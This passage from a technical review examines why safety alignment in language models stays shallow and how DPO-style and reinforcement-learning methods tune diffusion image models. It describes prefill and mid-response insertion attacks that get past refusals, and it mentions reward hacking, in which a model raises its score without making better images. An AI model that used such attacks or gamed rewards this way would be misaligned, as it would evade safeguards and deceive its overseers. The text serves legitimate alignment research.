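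Ma and colleagues trained a model to write "comply" or "refuse" before its reply, and their results partly fit the theory. The reward depended on that decision, and the aligned model diverged most from its unaligned counterpart around it. But they report that training also made the text after the decision more robust, which a strict horizon would not predict.

### The recovery penalty

If harm gives later positions no signal, one can add a term that does. Young's proposal is to draw harmful openings from some distribution $Q$ and penalize the model, at every position, for not turning back:

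$$\mu\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \in R \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is a set of recovery tokens such as "Sorry", $\mu$ is the penalty's strength, and $\gamma \le 1$ lets the penalty fade with depth. The openings come from $Q$ rather than the model, so training covers situations that the model would rarely produce.

In the best solution beyond the harm horizon, the penalty adds $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$ to the log-odds of a recovery token. Suppose the base model turns back with probability 0.01, or log-odds of −4.6. With $\mu = 5$ and no fading ($\gamma = 1$), the log-odds become 0.4 and the probability 0.60. The KL divergence at that position is then about 2.1, a large departure from the base model. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the shift at position 41 is only 0.64, and the probability rises only to 0.019. If the base model turns back only once in a million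 times, reaching a probability of one half takes a shift of 13.8.

This gives a theoretical reason for Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which also started from harmful openings that the model had not written. However, Young's guarantee covers only the recovery token, so a model could write "Sorry" and then carry on with the instructions.

### Autoregressive consistency

A second explanation starts from the fact that base models can finish a refusal unaided. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that a model learns little from tokens it already expects. They call a base model autoregressively consistent on a set of answers if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

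$$\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - \epsilon$$

In other words, once the opening is there, the model is almost certain of every further token, in refusals and harmful answers alike.

The softmax function turns the network's logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The matrix $A = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ describes how the probabilities respond to small changes in the logits. When one token has nearly all the probability, they hardly respond. Lyu and colleagues show that the squared entries of $A$ add up to less than $2\epsilon$ at late positions. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probabilities with respect to the weights is $A$ times the gradient of the logits. If the gradient of the logits has size at most $C$, the gradient of the probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

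Supervised tuning raises the log-probability of each refusal token. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, a late token contributes less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ to the gradient. The DPO gradient contains a sum of these token contributions for the refusal and another, with the opposite sign, for the harmful answer. Because the model is confident about the late tokens of both answers, early tokens contribute most of both sums. A small update leaves the late probabilities high, so the next update to them is also small. By induction, this holds for a fixed number of steps if the learning rate is small enough.

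Lyu and colleagues tested the assumption by running the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both models and both kinds of answer, the average probability of the true next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The researchers argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and see the result as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

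That softer version supports a much weaker conclusion. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a length between $1-p$ and $1.41(1-p)$. This is about 0.01 at a probability of 0.99, but between 0.5 and 0.71 at a probability of 0.5, roughly half of its largest possible value. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the theorem's bound without the factor $C$ is 2, which rules nothing out because no such gradient can be longer than 1.41. This level of confidence can explain weaker updates at late positions, but it can hardly explain a near absence of updates there.

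An average of 0.5 may also come from a mixture of near-certain and very uncertain tokens. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured the gradient of each token while tuning Llama-3-8B on preference pairs. Most tokens had small gradients and a few had very large ones, and less probable tokens tended to have larger gradients. This supports the softmax step of the argument, but uncertain tokens can occur anywhere. In one of their examples, the model has to sort five numbers, and the wrong number at the end of the rejected answer is among the uncertain tokens. Refusals are a special case because most of the uncertainty is about whether to refuse at all.

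The theory also predicts that harmful text should be able to take over in the middle of an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random point, adding a short piece of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-It. They then trained the Llama model further in three ways:

| Further training | Inserted text, 25 tokens | Inserted text, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
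|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals after harmful text at the worst of 32 random points | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on harmful openings, the method of Qi and colleagues, only partly carried over to text in the middle of a response. The success rates are probably too high, because an attack counted as successful whenever the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase, even if they were harmless. The comparison between rows is more reliable, and it suggests that a model can keep to a refusal for many tokens without having learned to return to one.

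### Weak gradients and early preference signals

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, AAAI 2026) attribute shallowness to how gradients travel through the network and propose two mechanisms. First, early tokens have shorter chains of dependencies, so their gradients are stronger, while later tokens' gradients become diluted in long contexts. Second, early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradients from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token affects little besides its own term.

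Bach and colleagues' experiments show where alignment is weak more clearly than they show why. For an aligned Llama-3.1-8B, the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 some twenty tokens later. During generation, they then penalized the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, most of which were punctuation and formatting. The success rate of four-token prefill attacks dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most ability tests barely changed. Keeping later predictions away from the base model's evidently helps, but it would help regardless of why they were close.

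The path-length mechanism is the less convincing of the two. A transformer computes the loss at all positions at once, and each prediction passes through the same number of layers. Pre-training has the same structure, yet models learn to predict late tokens very well. Qi and colleagues also changed predictions far into an answer with only 256 examples, which would be surprising if gradients there were inherently weak.

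A simpler explanation is that good and bad answers in the preference data differ mostly near the start. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports DPO runs on a dataset of general preference pairs, with each answer cut to its first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25%. The resulting models performed about as well as models tuned on the full answers, so most of what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one in this dataset must appear early. But a quarter of a 400-token answer is still 100 tokens, so the result does not explain a change that fades after five tokens. It also concerns general quality rather than safety, where the contrast between "I cannot" and "Sure" comes even sooner.

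### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also fail in a way unrelated to token position. Its loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred answers lose probability on average. The lost probability moves to other answers, and the loss does not control which ones.

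They showed the effect by using DPO on one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, to teach the model to prefer one single-word answer to another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved mostly to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

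This happens because of how a network scores words. It represents the context by a vector $h$ and each word by a vector $W$, and a word's logit is the inner product of the two. To widen the gap, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\mathrm{No}} - W_{\mathrm{Never}}$. The two words share much of their meaning, and the subtraction removes the shared part.

Suppose the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for mildness, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, −1) and "Yes" at (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2), which means less disagreement and more mildness. Half a step in that direction has these effects:

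| Word | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Never | −2.5 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

The log-probability gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2.5, which lowers the DPO loss, but the model now outputs "Yes" more often than "No".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the network's hidden vectors. Let $S^+$ be the sum of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer and $S^-$ the sum over the rejected one. The score is $\langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \|S^+\|^2$. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict the loss.

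The effect can be severe in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to unsafe requests, marked refusals as preferred, and ran DPO on the pairs. Both models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and DPO taught the model to prefer one to the other. On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity prevented the drop. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented it but raised refusals less.

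Later work traces the problem to answers that the DPO loss leaves out. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss also follows from an objective that penalizes drift only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the optimum of that objective reduces every answer in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that DPO fails to account for answers absent from its training data. Computing the exact likelihoods of two answers doesn't determine where the remaining probability goes.

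Preferred answers can keep losing probability over several passes through the data. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. The tuned model won 51.8% of comparisons with the original after one pass and 34.7% after four. A modified loss that restrains an answer more strongly as its probability falls kept the win rate near 51%.

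Displacement does not always weaken refusals. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) applied DPO to a range of base models, using safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. They plotted the probability of preferred answers for Gemma-2, where it fell considerably. Yet across the models, DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful output, though it also led to more refusals of harmless requests and poorer answers. Whether displacement weakens refusals seems to depend on which answers gain probability. If a diffusion model refuses less after DPO, its likelihood estimates could therefore be a cause, but so could the similarity of its training pairs.

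### Supplied answers and other orders of generation

Young's theorem concerns a reward on answers that the model samples itself, whereas DPO usually trains on supplied answers. In the two-token example, suppose DPO prefers "No" to "Sure here". Apart from a common weight, it pushes down the logit of "Sure" with a strength of 1 and that of "here" with a strength of 0.1, which is one minus the probability of "here". DPO does not use the harm score, so it pushes down "here" even if the first token alone determines the harm. This second push grows as "here" becomes less probable. It does not shrink as "Sure" becomes rarer, whereas it would if the model trained on its own samples.

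DPO can therefore affect tokens beyond the harm horizon, which is consistent with its partial success against prefill attacks. Young's conclusion that depth requires a new objective is too strong for DPO on supplied answers. In the example, the small factor of 0.1 limits DPO, which is the effect Lyu and colleagues describe. But their proof assumes that late tokens stay probable throughout training, which is doubtful for rejected answers. If the probability of a rejected token falls from 0.9 to 0.5, its gradient becomes about five times as large.

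Both theories assume left-to-right generation, so we can only infer what they imply for models that fill in tokens in any order. Young's decomposition should carry over if we count generation steps instead of positions. Each step would still shift the expected harm, and a policy gradient on the actual step probabilities would still vanish after the step that determines the harm. But that step could write any part of the text. The gradient also vanishes only if log-probability gradients average to zero over the model's own samples. The gradient of an ELBO need not average to zero, so late steps might receive updates unrelated to harm.

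The argument from the best solution also implies that an ideal any-order model would fill in the rest of an answer just as the reference model does once the tokens that determine the reward are in place. But if it fills in the end of an answer first, its predictions there must already reflect that a refusal is now more likely to come before it. It would therefore have to change at late positions too, even if the first few tokens alone determine the reward.

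The softmax step in the account by Lyu and colleagues holds unchanged for masked diffusion language models, but the link between confidence and position probably does not. These models become more confident as more of the answer becomes visible, and random masking often hides most of it, so tokens near the end can also receive large updates. The asymmetry that Bach and colleagues describe should also largely disappear in a network where every position can draw on every other. Image diffusion has no softmax over tokens. For a Gaussian denoising step, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean typically grows as the variance shrinks, so confidence would not weaken the signal in the same way. Likelihood displacement requires only a loss that depends on a gap, so it should occur in all of these models.

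## Diffusion-DPO: tuning an image model on preference pairs

An image model has no first token and no exact likelihood, so it offers a different test of what DPO does. Wallace and colleagues adapted the DPO loss to image models in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Their method, Diffusion-DPO, trains on pairs of images for the same prompt, one of which a person preferred. They applied it to two open text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, using pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices made by people who generated images on a website.

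### From whole denoising paths to four errors

A diffusion model starts from pure noise $y_T$ and removes noise step by step until it reaches the finished image $y_0$. The probability of $y_0$ is intractable, but the probability of a single path from $y_T$ to $y_0$ is easy to compute. Each step depends only on the one before it, so the path's probability is the product of its step probabilities, much as a text's probability under a language model is the product of its token probabilities.

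Wallace and colleagues therefore define the reward on the whole path $y_{0:T}$ instead of the finished image. The penalty for drift becomes a KL divergence between two distributions over paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between the images alone. From there the algebra follows ordinary DPO. An image's score is the average log-ratio over the paths by which the tuned model could have reached it:

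$$S(y_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{1:T} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid y_0)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{0:T})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{0:T})}\right]$$

The loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta[S(y^w) - S(y^l)])$. The score $S(y_0)$ approximates the exact log-ratio $\Delta(y_0)$, exceeding it by the KL divergence between the tuned and reference models' distributions over the paths to $y_0$. This divergence is zero before training and grows as training makes the two distributions differ. It cancels from the loss if it is the same for both images.

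Computing $S$ would still take hundreds of steps for each image under each model. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* shows how Jensen's inequality reduces this to one step. The log-ratio of a path is a sum over its steps. Let $\delta_t$ be the contribution of step $t$ for the preferred image minus that for the rejected one. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, the loss of an average is never larger than the average of the losses:

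$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\Big) \le \mathbb{E}_t\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T\delta_t)\big]$$

Training can then draw one random $t$ per pair and minimize the right-hand side, an upper bound on the loss. The bound can be loose. Suppose there are only two noise levels, with scores $\beta T\delta_t$ of −3 and 5. The average score is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31. The bound is the average of the losses at the two levels, 3.05 and 0.01, which is 1.53.

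The loss also needs a noisy image at step $t$. This image should come from the paths that the tuned model could have taken to the finished image, but nobody can sample those paths directly. Wallace and colleagues instead add noise to the finished image, which replaces the model's reverse process with the forward noising process. The replacement is accurate only if the model reverses the noising well, and with it the loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. However, the average log-ratio, summed over all steps, is now exactly the tuned model's ELBO minus the reference model's.

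A variant called D3PO avoids this replacement by taking the noisy images from the model's own generation process, as Liu and colleagues describe.

Each denoising step is a Gaussian with the same variance in both models, so its log-ratio comes down to a difference of squared errors. Write $e_\theta(y) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(y_t, t)\|^2$ for the tuned model's error in guessing the noise, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's. The final loss compares four such errors at one random noise level:

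$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-B\,\big[(e_\theta(y^w) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w)) - (e_\theta(y^l) - e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The factor $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps $T$ and a weight for the noise level. In theory the weight varies with $t$, but Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* that earlier methods treated it as a constant in practice. This approximation changes how much each noise level counts.

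Take a pair with these errors, averaged over the values in the image:

| | Reference model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | 0.1200 | 0.1195 | −0.0005 |
| Rejected image | 0.1300 | 0.1302 | +0.0002 |

With $B = 2{,}000$, the score is 2,000 × 0.0007 = 1.4 and the loss is 0.22. $B$ has to be large because tuning changes the errors very little.

### A separate loss at every noise level

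Diffusion-DPO's use of Jensen's inequality may affect the depth of the alignment. In a language model, DPO sums the log-ratios of all tokens before applying $-\log\sigma$, so a large gain on the first token shrinks the update for the whole pair, including later tokens. Diffusion-DPO uses the inequality to apply $-\log\sigma$ at each noise level separately, so a gain at one level does not shrink the update at another.

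In the earlier example, averaging the scores first gives both noise levels an update weight of $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$. Separate losses give a weight of 0.95 to the level where the score is −3 and 0.007 to the level where it is 5, so training concentrates on the noise levels where the model still ranks the pair wrongly. We would therefore expect Diffusion-DPO to spread its changes over the whole of generation more than DPO does in a language model. If so, an approximation used because exact likelihoods are unavailable would make alignment deeper.

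This is an inference from the form of the loss, and there are reasons to doubt it. The network uses the same weights at all noise levels, so an update at one level also changes its output at the others. A single noise draw can also make a pair look wrongly ranked by chance. And the loss applies the label of the finished images at every level, although people never judged the noisy versions. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) scored intermediate images with two automatic judges and found that the ranking of these images does not always match that of the finished ones. Training the model to follow the final ranking at every level may therefore sometimes teach it the wrong preference.

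One response is to build new pairs during generation. The method in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) samples several candidates for the next step from the same noisy image. A preference model that works on noisy images then picks the best and worst candidates, and the DPO loss compares those two.

Kang and colleagues come closest to measuring which denoising steps change most with tuning. They divided the noise levels into ten intervals and, using 500 held-out Pick-a-Pic pairs for each, computed how much the tuned model's error differed from the reference model's. The differences were smaller at the early, noisy steps than at the later ones. Shallow alignment in language models shows the opposite pattern, with the largest change at the start.

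We can infer little about plain Diffusion-DPO from this measurement, because the model was trained with a modified method that also updates the reference model. A difference in error is also not a KL divergence, since two models can predict different noise and have the same error. Denoising errors vary greatly across noise levels, which limits how much they can change. A small change early in denoising can alter the whole composition, while a larger change later may affect only texture.

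Still, the result suggests that preference tuning may leave the early steps close to the base model's. These steps fix the layout, which often determines whether an image contains unwanted content, so this could matter when developers use the loss for safety. Kang and colleagues describe Diffusion-DPO's changes to images as subtle. When they sampled early steps more often in training and changed nothing else, the average win rate against the original model fell from 69.4% to 67.8%.

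The choice of noise levels affects what a model learns in reward-based training too. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) compared training on the first quarter of the noise levels, the last quarter and all of them. Training only on the last quarter led to much more reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without making better images. This probably happened because the reward model gave smooth images higher scores.

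The loss penalizes wrong rankings at every noise level, but training on it does not guarantee correct rankings at any of them on new images. Kang and colleagues tested the publicly released Diffusion-DPO model on 5,000 held-out pairs, and it ranked 48.3% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Random noise in the scores pulls accuracy towards 50%, but the researchers' own version reached 60.1% on the same test.

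### Forward KL minimization

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, analyse which distribution the loss steers the model towards. They replace the pair of images with $K$ samples from the reference model and weight each by its reward. As $K$ grows without limit, the gradient of the loss becomes the gradient of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^* \,\|\, \hat p_\theta\big), \qquad \hat p^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R}, \qquad \hat p_\theta \propto \pi_\theta^{\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\beta}$$

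where all distributions are over whole denoising paths. The target $\hat p^*$ is the reference model reweighted by reward, and $\hat p_\theta$ is a mixture of the tuned and the reference model on the log scale. This is a forward KL divergence, meaning that it averages over the target. It heavily penalizes a model that rarely produces something the target favours. A reverse KL divergence averages over the model's own outputs and penalizes those that the target makes improbable.

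If the network cannot match the target exactly, the direction matters. Suppose it can represent only two distributions over three kinds of image:

| Kind of image | Target | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, style A | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Disliked | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Liked, style B | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The broad model scores better than the narrow one on forward KL (0.34 against 1.14), although a third of the broad model's images are of the disliked kind. The narrow model scores better on reverse KL (0.45 against 0.70). Li and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained a small diffusion model on points in a plane. Diffusion-DPO moved the samples away from the undesirable region but spread them out, whereas a reverse-KL version gathered them around the larger of two preferred clusters.

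In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) describe existing methods as based on reverse KL, by which they mean the penalty that keeps the tuned model near the reference model. This does not contradict Li and colleagues, who compare the tuned model with the ideal solution of that penalized objective.

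The forward-KL result has limited bearing on real training because it requires unlimited samples from the reference model, whereas Pick-a-Pic contains pairs of images, many of them from other models. The proof also covers the loss on whole paths, which the practical loss only approximates. The argument does not depend on missing likelihoods and would work equally well with the exact log-ratios of a language model, so any tendency to spread out comes from the DPO objective and not from the ELBO.

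DMPO, the reverse-KL method, uses the same four denoising errors with a different outer function. The DPO loss keeps falling as the score grows, but DMPO's loss is lowest at a finite score, which is 4.6 in the setting Li and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Some of DMPO's advantage could therefore come from not pushing the score up indefinitely.

### Human ratings and later methods

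Wallace and colleagues reported that human raters preferred the tuned SDXL to both the original and a larger version that uses a second model to refine the images. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), Stable Diffusion 3's developers later tested the method on base models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They trained only small added matrices, for 4,000 and 2,000 steps respectively, and had about three people vote on each of 128 prompts. They concluded that the method works for human preference, and found that the images were generally more pleasing and had better spelling.

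Comparisons with later methods rest mostly on reward models instead of human votes. Li and colleagues used five automatic scores to compare images from each tuned model with images from the untuned one. Averaging their five win rates on Pick-a-Pic test prompts gives:

| Tuning method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.8% | 56.0% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 67.6% | 67.1% |
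| DSPO (based on score matching) | 74.2% | 56.7% |
| DMPO (reverse KL) | 77.8% | 67.0% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO does worse than supervised fine-tuning, which needs no likelihood of rejected images. On SDXL, Diffusion-DPO does better. This is probably because the images in Pick-a-Pic came from early SDXL versions and from Dreamlike, an improved relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Copying them helps a weaker model more than one that already produces images of that quality.

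DMPO's clear lead on the older model disappears on SDXL by this average, though DMPO still wins 67% of direct comparisons with Diffusion-DPO on one of the five scores. Li and colleagues also ran a human study, only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, in which DMPO beat all the other methods across 1,500 judgements on 100 prompts.

Kang and colleagues obtained larger gains by periodically replacing the reference model with the current model during training. They stopped once the reference had drifted a set distance from the original; replacing it without a limit ruined the images. Limited replacement alone raised the average win rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 69.4% to 76.8%, and putting more weight on early steps as well raised it to 78.8%. On SDXL, the two changes together reached 69.3%, compared with 65.1% for the released Diffusion-DPO model. The staged curriculum for language models also replaced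 the reference model during training, so the benefit is not specific to inexact likelihoods.

Small differences between methods deserve little weight, because the papers report different scores even for untuned SDXL on PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic itself. Li and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's average PickScore from 0.2271 to 0.2314. On the same test prompts, *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.2290 before tuning and 0.2288 after. Both papers used 50 denoising steps and the same strength of prompt guidance.

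### Rising errors on preferred images

Like the original DPO loss, the Diffusion-DPO loss depends only on a difference, here between the changes in the two images' denoising errors. In the example with four errors, the preferred image's error fell by 0.0005 and the rejected image's rose by 0.0002. If both errors had risen instead, by 0.0003 for the preferred image and 0.0010 for the rejected one, the score would still be 1.4 and the loss 0.22, though the model would have become worse at denoising both images.

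Fu and colleagues observed this when they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap widened as intended, but the errors on preferred and rejected images both tended to rise. With prolonged training, the generated images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts. Automatic scores improved at first and then levelled off or declined.

The cause lies in how the two images' gradients relate. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred image's error with respect to the weights and $g_l$ that of the rejected image's error. Leaving aside a common factor, a training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(g_w - g_l)$. To first order, this changes the preferred image's error by

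$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

The preferred image's error rises whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w = (1, 0)$ and $g_l = (2, 1)$, the weights move by $\eta(1, 1)$, which raises the preferred image's error by $\eta$ and the rejected image's by $3\eta$. The gap widens by $2\eta$, so the loss falls. Two images made for the same prompt often look alike, so it is plausible that their gradients overlap this way.

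Sun and colleagues offer a different reason to expect damage. They show that as training advances, the loss becomes more sensitive to the rejected image's probability than to the preferred one's. If tuning has doubled the preferred image's probability ratio and halved the rejected one's, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected image's ratio. But this holds only for the ratios. The denoising errors correspond to the logarithms of the ratios, and the loss is equally sensitive to both logarithms, so the overlap of gradients is the better explanation.

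That explanation does not depend on the likelihood being approximate. Language models with exact likelihoods can also lose probability on preferred answers under DPO, an effect called likelihood displacement. Image models may have less protection, though, because a diffusion network can become worse at denoising every image at once, whereas the probability a language model takes from some answers must go to others. The rise in error lowers only the ELBO, so it does not by itself prove that preferred images became less probable, but the visible decline in quality shows that the model got worse.

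The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose is to shrink the rejected image's gradient by a factor of

$$\lambda = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

with $\lambda$ capped at 1, and set to 1 if the gradients do not conflict. The constant $\mu$ adds a safety margin. In the example, $\mu = 0$ gives $\lambda = 0.5$. The weights then move by $\eta(0, 0.5)$, which leaves the preferred image's error unchanged and raises the rejected image's by $0.5\eta$. To save compute, the method uses gradients with respect to the network's output instead of its weights, which gave almost the same results.

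With this change, the error on preferred images fell early in training and stayed low. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new version won 67.9% of comparisons with plain Diffusion-DPO, averaged over five automatic scores, and its gains lasted through longer training. Improvements on SDXL were smaller. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers set $\mu$ to 0.9, which cuts the rejected image's influence to a tenth of the calculated limit. This setting brings the method close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images, which already beat Diffusion-DPO on this model.

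## Reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion with two likelihood estimates

Diffusion-DPO learns from finished images, so it must estimate the denoising steps behind them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training images, so a developer can record the steps. Two methods from 2023 used these recorded steps to work without an exact likelihood, while several newer ones have returned to the ELBO. Researchers have now compared both estimates on the same model, so we can see how much the choice matters.

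### Denoising steps as actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as an action. The network receives the prompt $x$ and the noisy image $y_t$, and the action is the slightly cleaner image $y_{t-1}$ that the sampler draws. Only the finished image $y_0$ earns a reward. Because each step is a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$ and fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$, the log-probability of an action is

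$$\log \pi_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x) = -\frac{\|y_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(y_t, x, t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

The policy gradient adds up the steps of the path:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{0:T} \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[r(x, y_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{t-1} \mid y_t, x)\Big]$$

Suppose the network predicts 0.50 for one pixel, $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.54. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the prediction is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. Training moves the prediction towards 0.54 if the finished image scores above average for its prompt, and away from 0.54 if it scores below average.

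In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method at the same time and proved that, under mild conditions, this gradient equals the gradient of the average reward of the finished images. The reward depends only on $y_0$, so averaging it over images or over paths gives the same number. Training on a reward therefore does not require the likelihood of an image.

Penalizing drift directly would require image likelihoods, so DPOK, like Diffusion-DPO, instead penalizes the divergence between paths, summed over the steps. A model that reached exactly the same images by different paths would still be penalized.

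Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted training, which applies the ordinary denoising loss to the model's own images and gives high-reward images more weight. This amounts to maximizing a reward-weighted ELBO. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO did clearly better on all three tasks: making images more compressible, making them less compressible, and raising a predicted aesthetic score. Black and colleagues took this as evidence for DDPO's path-based approach over the ELBO. But the methods also differ in that DDPO makes low-reward images less probable, while reward-weighted training gives them little or no weight.

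### What Flow-GRPO added

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to flow-matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. It keeps the denoising steps as actions, the Gaussian step probabilities and the step-by-step KL penalty. Flow-matching models normally add no noise during generation, so the starting noise completely determines the image. With $\sigma_t$ at zero, there is nothing to explore and the log-probability above is undefined. Flow-GRPO therefore adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the mean so that the images at each noise level keep their original distribution.

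GRPO was developed for language models. Here, the model makes a group of images for each prompt, and an image's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The loss multiplies each advantage by a ratio, which is the probability of a denoising step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that made the image. Clipping this ratio limits how far a single batch can move the model.

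Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. Generating the training images in 10 steps instead of 40 sped up training more than fourfold. Training on prompts with two to four objects also raised the model's score on prompts asking for five or six, from 0.13 to 0.48.

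### A comparison of estimates, losses and samplers

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, set out to vary the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately. They also used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their path-based estimate is the one behind Flow-GRPO, the sum of the step log-probabilities along the recorded path:

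$$\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_{t_{i-1}} \mid y_{t_i}, x)$$

Each term is exact, but the total describes one path and not the image. The ELBO-based estimate discards the path and adds new noise $\epsilon$ to the finished image:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(y_t, x, t) - v\|^2\Big], \qquad y_t = (1-t)\,y_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

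Here $v = \epsilon - y_0$ is the direction from the image to the noise, which a flow-matching network learns to predict. Both formulas leave out constants that do not affect training.

The path-based estimate needs a sampler with random steps, since a deterministic step has no usable probability. The ELBO works with any sampler and requires storing only the final image.

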